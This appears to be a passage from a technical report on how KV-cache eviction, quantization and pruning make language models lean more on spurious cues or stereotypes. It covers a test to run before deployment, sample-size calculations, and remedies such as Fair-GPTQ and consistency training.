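The certificate was better at distinguishing wrong answers caused by eviction from those the model would have got wrong anyway. It scored 0.749 and 0.727 at the two lengths, while the model's confidence scored 0.542 and 0.469. This helps a developer decide which questions to run again with the full cache. The certificate does not identify shortcuts, because it measures the size of an error and not whether the error favours the cue.

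### Eviction before and after the question

In Xie and Alanwar's tests on documents of up to 16,000 tokens, accuracy depended far more on whether the question was available during eviction than on whether the policy was random. With the question available and a quarter of the cache kept, 6.2% of the answers that were correct with the full cache became wrong under their random policy. When policies had to compress the text before the question arrived, 40% to 58% of such answers became wrong.

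When the question was available, the random policy and a fixed top-score policy differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. A good score can evidently identify the relevant text when there is a question to compare the text with. But evidence that has little in common with the question may still be discarded. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues warn of this for facts that link two steps of reasoning. The phrase "step-free only" is similarly hard to connect with the question "Which one?".

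The results are worst in long conversations, where the system compresses old messages before the user asks about them. In one example, a user asked for a wifi password mentioned ten turns earlier, when the assistant had retained 15% of its cache. With the top-score policy, the assistant generated a made-up password with 97.7% confidence.

Xie and Alanwar also built a system that answers again from the full cache whenever the certificate reaches 1. In thirty-turn conversations with a 10% cache, it answered 97% of questions correctly, compared with 9% for the top-score policy. This result mostly shows the value of keeping a full copy of the cache, because the certificate triggered a second attempt for 95% of answers.

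With a 25% cache, the certificate was usually below 1, although the model answered correctly only 13% to 23% of the time with either compressed cache. The researchers attribute these failures to facts that the model can no longer retrieve, which the certificate does not measure. A fact stated only once is the most likely to be lost this way, so the certificate may give no warning when the only evidence against a repeated cue has been lost.

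### The missing experiment

The most closely related study of spurious cues, *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), examined how removing patches of an image affects worst-group accuracy in image models. In pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds, background patches ranked above the bird in every subgroup. In celebrity photographs, where the cue is part of the person, the order was reversed. A policy that keeps high-ranking patches could therefore strengthen one shortcut and weaken another, but these models have no cache of earlier text.

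*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) reports that a language model with a compressed cache can still answer correctly when its reasoning has become invalid, incomplete or easily disrupted by a misleading claim. Being easily misled resembles reliance on a spurious cue, but the study did not compare cue-aligned with cue-conflicting cases under random eviction.

To settle the question, an experiment would need to run the four-cell cue test while randomly evicting prompt tokens from the cache. It would include cues to both right and wrong answers, and vary how often the evidence and the cue appear. "Not enough information" would have to be an answer option, since it is the right response when the evidence has been evicted. The evidence and the cue would also need similar lengths and positions, because older tokens go through more rounds of random eviction.

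Three explanations would then predict different results:

| Cause of the extra errors | Evidence once, cue five times | Evidence five times, cue once | Evidence protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of whatever appears least often | Cue effect grows | Cue effect shrinks | Little or no growth |
| More weight on any surviving cue | Cue effect grows | Grows when the cue survives | Cue effect grows |
| General damage | Errors rise with or without the cue | Errors rise with or without the cue | Errors rise with or without the cue |

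Random eviction is well suited to testing whether losing evidence makes a model rely more on spurious cues. Researchers could run the same prompt hundreds of times, evicting a different random set of tokens each time, and compare the answers when the evidence survived with the answers when it did not. Because chance alone would decide which tokens survived, a difference between the two sets of answers would be due to the missing tokens. A fixed policy that scores tokens can't be tested this way because it keeps the same tokens every time.

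Some runs should use the same random draw for every head and layer, so that there is a definite list of surviving words. The baseline suggested for the hotel prompt requires such a list. The remaining runs should use separate draws, as real systems do, and record how many heads kept the evidence.

The test would also need many questions. With 1,000 independent questions in each of the four cells, chance alone would typically shift the measured change in reliance by about three percentage points. Using the same questions in all four cells would reduce this error, but a study with 100 questions could still easily miss a real effect of five points.

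## How can the damage be detected and reduced?

A developer can detect much of the damage before release by giving the original and compressed models the same questions and counting how many answers got worse and how many got better in each subgroup. Detecting a moderate loss takes several hundred questions per subgroup, far more than some published bias tests have. Several remedies have reduced shortcut errors or stereotyped answers in experiments, but some require retraining, and one also makes models less likely to follow correct cues.

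### A test before deployment

The test has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the subgroups and the smallest loss that would matter. Cue-conflicting cases should be one of the subgroups.
2. Where possible, write each question in three versions: with a cue to the right answer, with a cue to a wrong one and with no cue.
3. Run both models exactly as users will meet them, with the same software, chips, cache format, eviction budget and system prompt. Run the original twice, to see how many answers change without compression.
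4. In each subgroup, count the answers that went from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains).
5. Check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, and report both counts along with the accuracies.

For the last step, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947). The test ignores questions on which the two models score the same. If compression did no net harm, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Suppose 200 questions produce 20 losses and 10 gains. Thirty coin tosses give at least 20 heads 4.9% of the time, so this is borderline evidence of harm. With 40 losses and 20 gains among 400 questions, accuracy falls by the same five points, but the chance of at least 40 losses is only 0.7%.

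Kübler's team, at Amazon, applied the test to versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

| Version | Scores that changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run a second time | 1.3% | −0.02 points |
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | 8.7% | −0.04 points |
| 8-bit floating-point cache and attention | 9.0% | 0.79 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 points |

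(A negative loss is a small gain.) The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same share of scores, but only the one with the compressed cache did significant net harm. Kübler and colleagues conclude that these changes, called flips, are a poor warning sign on their own. This holds for overall accuracy, but flips that cancel out overall can still hide opposite changes in two subgroups, as Wu and colleagues found for male and female pronouns.

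A compressed model's accuracy can depend on the software that runs it. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, while the original scored 57.2%. The same 4-bit weights lost much less accuracy in another program, so the researchers suspect a bug in vLLM. A developer who tested the weights only in the other program and then released them in vLLM would have missed the larger drop.

### How many questions the test needs

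Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model answers its own set of questions, the number needed per model is roughly

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

where 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages. If both models answer the same questions, only the share of scores that change matters:

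7.85 × (share lost + share gained) ÷ 0.05²

With 10% lost and 5% gained, that is about 470 questions. The number depends heavily on how many scores change:

| Lost | Gained | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 20% | 15% | 1,100 |

The bottom row is what two models with unrelated answers would produce, so pairing the questions saves nothing there. (These figures allow for changes in either direction. A one-sided test would need about 370 questions in the middle case.)

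All 470 questions have to belong to the subgroup being tested. If the subgroup makes up 2% of ordinary inputs, a random sample would need 23,500 questions to include that many. For entailment examples with negation, which made up 0.7% of the MultiNLI training set, it would need more than 60,000. Writing rare cases takes much less work than finding them by random sampling.

The one-sided test often misses large losses in small subgroups. If a subgroup has 50 questions, and on average 12.5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by ten points, but the test would miss this more than half the time. If fewer than five answers change, the result cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every change is from right to wrong.

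A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of safety. For example, eight losses and five gains among 100 questions are compatible with anything from a gain of about four points to a loss of about ten. Reporting that range is more useful than reporting no significant difference.

Showing that reliance on a shortcut has grown takes even more questions, because accuracy must be shown to drop more on conflicting cases than on aligned ones. If 15% of scores change in each group and the questions are independent, detecting a five-point difference between the two drops takes about 940 questions per group.

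Kübler and colleagues also found a way to save computing time. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions on which its score never changed. This cut a 12,032-question exam nearly in half but kept 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights. The method does not help when a test has too few rare cases, because the removed questions carried almost no information about the loss.

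### False alarms from many subgroups

If a developer tests 40 separate subgroups at the 5% level and compression has harmed none of them, about two will look harmed, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Dividing the threshold by 40 brings that chance below 5% but raises the number of questions needed in each subgroup from 470 to about 990.

A less wasteful check compares the largest loss with what chance would produce. Kübler and colleagues do this for benchmarks, and the same method works for subgroups. A program replaces every changed score with a coin toss, records the largest standardised loss in any subgroup, and repeats this thousands of times. The real loss counts only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated losses. If subgroups overlap, each changed score should get a single toss, used in every subgroup that contains it.

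This check can find damage that an overall test misses. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points across all the benchmarks, which chance could easily explain. But a loss as large as its worst on a single benchmark would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. That could still be a false alarm, because the researchers tested more than a dozen versions. Retesting that benchmark or subgroup with new questions would be the best way to find out.

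### Softer training targets for easy examples

Du and colleagues developed a remedy for the pruned and distilled BERT models whose accuracy fell on tests such as HANS. Their method, robust model compression, makes the small model less certain about examples that a shortcut could probably solve. It works as follows:

1. Prune BERT to five different degrees and record the loss of each pruned model on every training example.
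2. Compute how much the five losses vary. Examples with similar losses count as easy, and examples whose losses vary widely count as hard.
3. Convert this variation into a difficulty d. The hardest example gets 1 and the easiest gets a chosen minimum, such as 0.5 for MNLI.
4. Raise each of the full model's answer probabilities to the power d, and rescale them to add up to one.
5. Train the compressed model mainly to match these softened probabilities, with a small weight on the correct labels.

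Suppose the full model gives "contradiction" a probability of 98% and the other two answers 1% each. If the example is hard (d = 1), the compressed model is trained to match these probabilities. If it is easy (d = 0.5), the targets become 83%, 8% and 8%, so training gives the compressed model less reason to predict "contradiction" with near certainty whenever "not" appears.

Examples can be split into easy and hard groups without anyone labeling the cues. On MNLI, this split agreed in 82.8% of cases with one based on a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. But if all five models get an example badly wrong, their losses could also be similar, and the example would count as easy.

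| Model | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric FEVER, first version | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 48.9 |
| 40% of weights removed | 84.0 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 46.6 |
| Same, all targets softened equally | 84.2 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 47.2 |
| Same, softened by difficulty | 84.2 | 58.6 | 61.9 | 47.6 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| MiniLM, softened by difficulty | 83.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 47.0 |

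On HANS, the method recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points lost to pruning. Matching the full model's unsoftened probabilities accounted for 1.5 points of that gain, softening all of them equally added 0.3, and adjusting the softening to difficulty added 2.1. HANS scores vary a lot between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The method hardly helped on PAWS.

The pruned model's accuracy gap between easy and hard MNLI items narrowed from 16.1 to 14.4 points, partly because accuracy on easy items fell by 0.7 points. Accuracy on hard items rose by 1.0 point.

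The main drawback is the amount of training, since a developer has to produce five pruned models and then train the compressed one on the task. Du and colleagues did not test quantization. The method is also hard to apply to a chat model, which has no single set of labelled training examples to sort by difficulty.

### A bias term in the quantizer

Fair-GPTQ needs no retraining. GPTQ, the method it modifies, chooses rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, add a penalty for treating two matched sentences differently. One sentence contains a stereotype and the other its opposite, as in "He is good at math" and "She is good at math". If X₀ and X₁ are the layer's inputs for the two sentences, W its original weights and W′ the new ones, the method minimises

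‖WX₀ − W′X₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − W′X₁‖² + α‖W′(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms keep the output accurate for each sentence, and the third shrinks the difference between them. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

The quantizer first adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, then rounds them and compensates for the errors as GPTQ does. For example, a layer might have two inputs, one that is 1 for both sentences and one, carrying gender, that is 1 for one sentence and −1 for the other. The adjustment leaves the weight on the first input unchanged and multiplies the weight on gender by 1 ÷ (1 + 2α). At α = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the gender weight shrinks by a sixth before any rounding.

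Fair-GPTQ therefore partly edits the original model, which explains how the quantized model can be less biased than the full-precision one. The table gives accuracy on UnQover and HellaSwag. UnQover consists of questions about social groups, and the correct answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Model | UnQover: original → GPTQ → Fair-GPTQ | HellaSwag: original → GPTQ → Fair-GPTQ |
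|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.6% → 33.3% → 58.9% | 62.7% → 62.3% → 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1% → 14.0% → 26.7% | 57.5% → 57.3% → 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 70.1% → 77.8% | 57.1% → 56.4% → 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% → 71.7% → 73.6% | 57.0% → 56.6% → 55.5% |

A model could score well on UnQover just by answering "unknown" more often. BBQ questions whose text supports the anti-stereotypical answer are a better test, because the stereotype conflicts with the evidence. Proskurina and colleagues report results on this test for OPT-6.7B, an older model. The bias score was lower than with ordinary GPTQ for nationality (4.2 versus 10.9) and gender (1.9 versus 3.4), but higher for disability and race.

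The penalty also needs careful tuning. In Mistral, raising α to 0.25 lifted UnQover accuracy to 75.5%, but at 0.5 UnQover accuracy dropped to 39.5% and HellaSwag accuracy fell to 54.8%. The finished model is as small and fast as an ordinary GPTQ model, but the developer has to supply matched sentences for every group of concern. The penalty might also weaken distinctions that a model needs, such as between "her" and "him" when the reader can tell who is meant only from the pronoun.

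Another approach keeps some weights at full precision. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) score each weight by how strongly it affects stereotypes and responses to harmful requests, relative to its effect on general ability. Their main version keeps the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. That averages 11.2 bits per weight, so most of the memory saving is lost. Protecting only 20% would average 6.4 bits.

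Protecting weights does not fully explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 15.2% of harmful requests in Korean at full precision, 9.6% after AWQ and 66.1% with the protected weights. Preserving original weights should at most restore the full-precision rate of about 15%, so some other effect of the mixed precision must have contributed.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training trains a model to ignore a cue, whether or not compression has strengthened the cue's effect. In the version Chua's team introduced, the developer records the model's answers to plain questions, adds a cue such as "I believe the answer is B" to each question, and trains the model to give the recorded answers. Other versions train the model to keep its internal activations, its attention patterns or how often it gives the suggested answer the same with and without the cue.

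Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) compared all four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. All four reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions. In Gemma, the reduction ranged from about half to more than three quarters, depending on the version. It was smaller for kinds of cue absent from the training data.

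After training, the models also followed correct suggestions far less often. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

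This happens because a model can meet the training goal perfectly by ignoring the cue. Ignoring it can reduce accuracy when the cue is real evidence. In the earlier example of an adviser who is right 80% of the time, a model that had learned to ignore advice would be right 27% of the time instead of 73%.

Changing the targets did not solve the problem. In one variant, the researchers trained the model towards the right answer when the cue was correct, and it kept more of its response to correct cues but resisted wrong ones less. They point to a more promising method from another team, which uses cues that are right half the time and rewards only correct answers. Models trained that way still did well when the cue was right.

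The cue's position also mattered. All the training cues came before the question, and when the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the versions that match activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the cue-following. Training with cues in several positions made the reduction work at the end too, but in Llama it halved the effect for cues at the start.

Gupta and colleagues did not quantize their models, but one of their checks suggests that compression could disturb such a repair. They trained small add-on weights and merged them into the model's 16-bit weights, which rounds them slightly. In 48 of 51 trained models, merging changed the results by more than a tolerance set in advance. Developers should therefore measure cue-following after the final compression step. They should also score complete answers, because scoring only the first output token gave a different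 result on up to a fifth of the prompts.

### Does the calibration sample help rare groups?

An obvious remedy is to choose a calibration sample that includes rare groups. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) made the first extensive study of how the choice of calibration data affects performance and found substantial differences.

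The choice of calibration data seems to matter less for quantization than for pruning. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024), Gemma 2B's average accuracy differed between the best and worst calibration samples by 0.6 percentage points with AWQ and 2.0 with GPTQ, compared with 3.2 and 7.5 with two pruning methods.

The most direct evidence on rare groups comes from work on languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* kept the sample size constant and changed only the languages. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on three multilingual tests after 4-bit GPTQ.

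| Calibration text | Inference (XNLI) | Story endings | Knowledge (Global MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5% | 65.0% | 48.9% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 63.0% | 44.3% |
| Ten languages equally | 45.5% | 65.8% | 50.2% |
| 112 languages | 45.5% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

The mixed samples raised scores by at most 1.6 points, little more than the uncertainty of about one point in each score. Using Swahili text alone lowered the knowledge test score by 4.6 points. The researchers attribute its poor results with GPTQ to a narrow range of activations, which left the quantizer poorly calibrated for larger values in other text. A sample that represents one rare group well can therefore worsen results for everyone else, so a mixture is safer.

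Adding sentences about demographic groups to the calibration data did little by itself. When Proskurina and colleagues calibrated ordinary GPTQ for Qwen2.5-7B with web text and with two sets of sentences about stereotypes, UnQover accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 72.0%. The choice of calibration data mattered more with the bias term. One set of sentences then raised accuracy by 1.8 points over ordinary GPTQ, and the other, which covers more groups, raised it by 7.3. The paired sentences apparently help little unless the bias term pushes the quantizer to treat them alike.

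Another way to choose a calibration sample is to select texts that together activate as many important outlier channels as possible, as in *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026). This method beat random sampling on five benchmarks, especially when the samples were small. The paper warns that calibration can affect subgroups in unexpected ways and advises developers to test for this. None of these calibration studies used cue-conflicting cases to check whether a better sample weakens a shortcut.

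### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in what a developer has to supply.

| Remedy | Retraining | Labels or examples needed | Extra memory in use | Test on cue-conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened targets | Yes, plus five pruned models | Task answers, but no group labels | None | HANS, symmetric FEVER and PAWS, but only for pruned and distilled BERT |
| Fair-GPTQ | No | Matched sentences about each group | None | BBQ with anti-stereotypical answers, with mixed results in one 4-bit model |
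| Protected weights | No | Stereotype pairs and harmful requests | 6.4 to 11.2 bits per weight instead of 4 | Only as part of a combined score for toxic comments |
| Consistency training | Yes | Examples of the cue, but no group labels | None after merging | Wrong suggestions, in models without quantization |
| Broader calibration sample | No | Text from each group or language | None | None |

Rotation before rounding doesn't require these labels, and it limited the damage on images of animals with unusual backgrounds. For KV-cache eviction, giving each instruction an equal share of the cache budget or protecting the whole prompt from eviction keeps evidence available without any training.

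If a compressed model loses accuracy both with and without the shortcut cue, it needs more bits or a better quantizer, and consistency training would address the wrong problem. If it loses accuracy only when the cue is present, the developer can try a remedy aimed at that cue, then test it on new questions where the cue sometimes points to the right answer.
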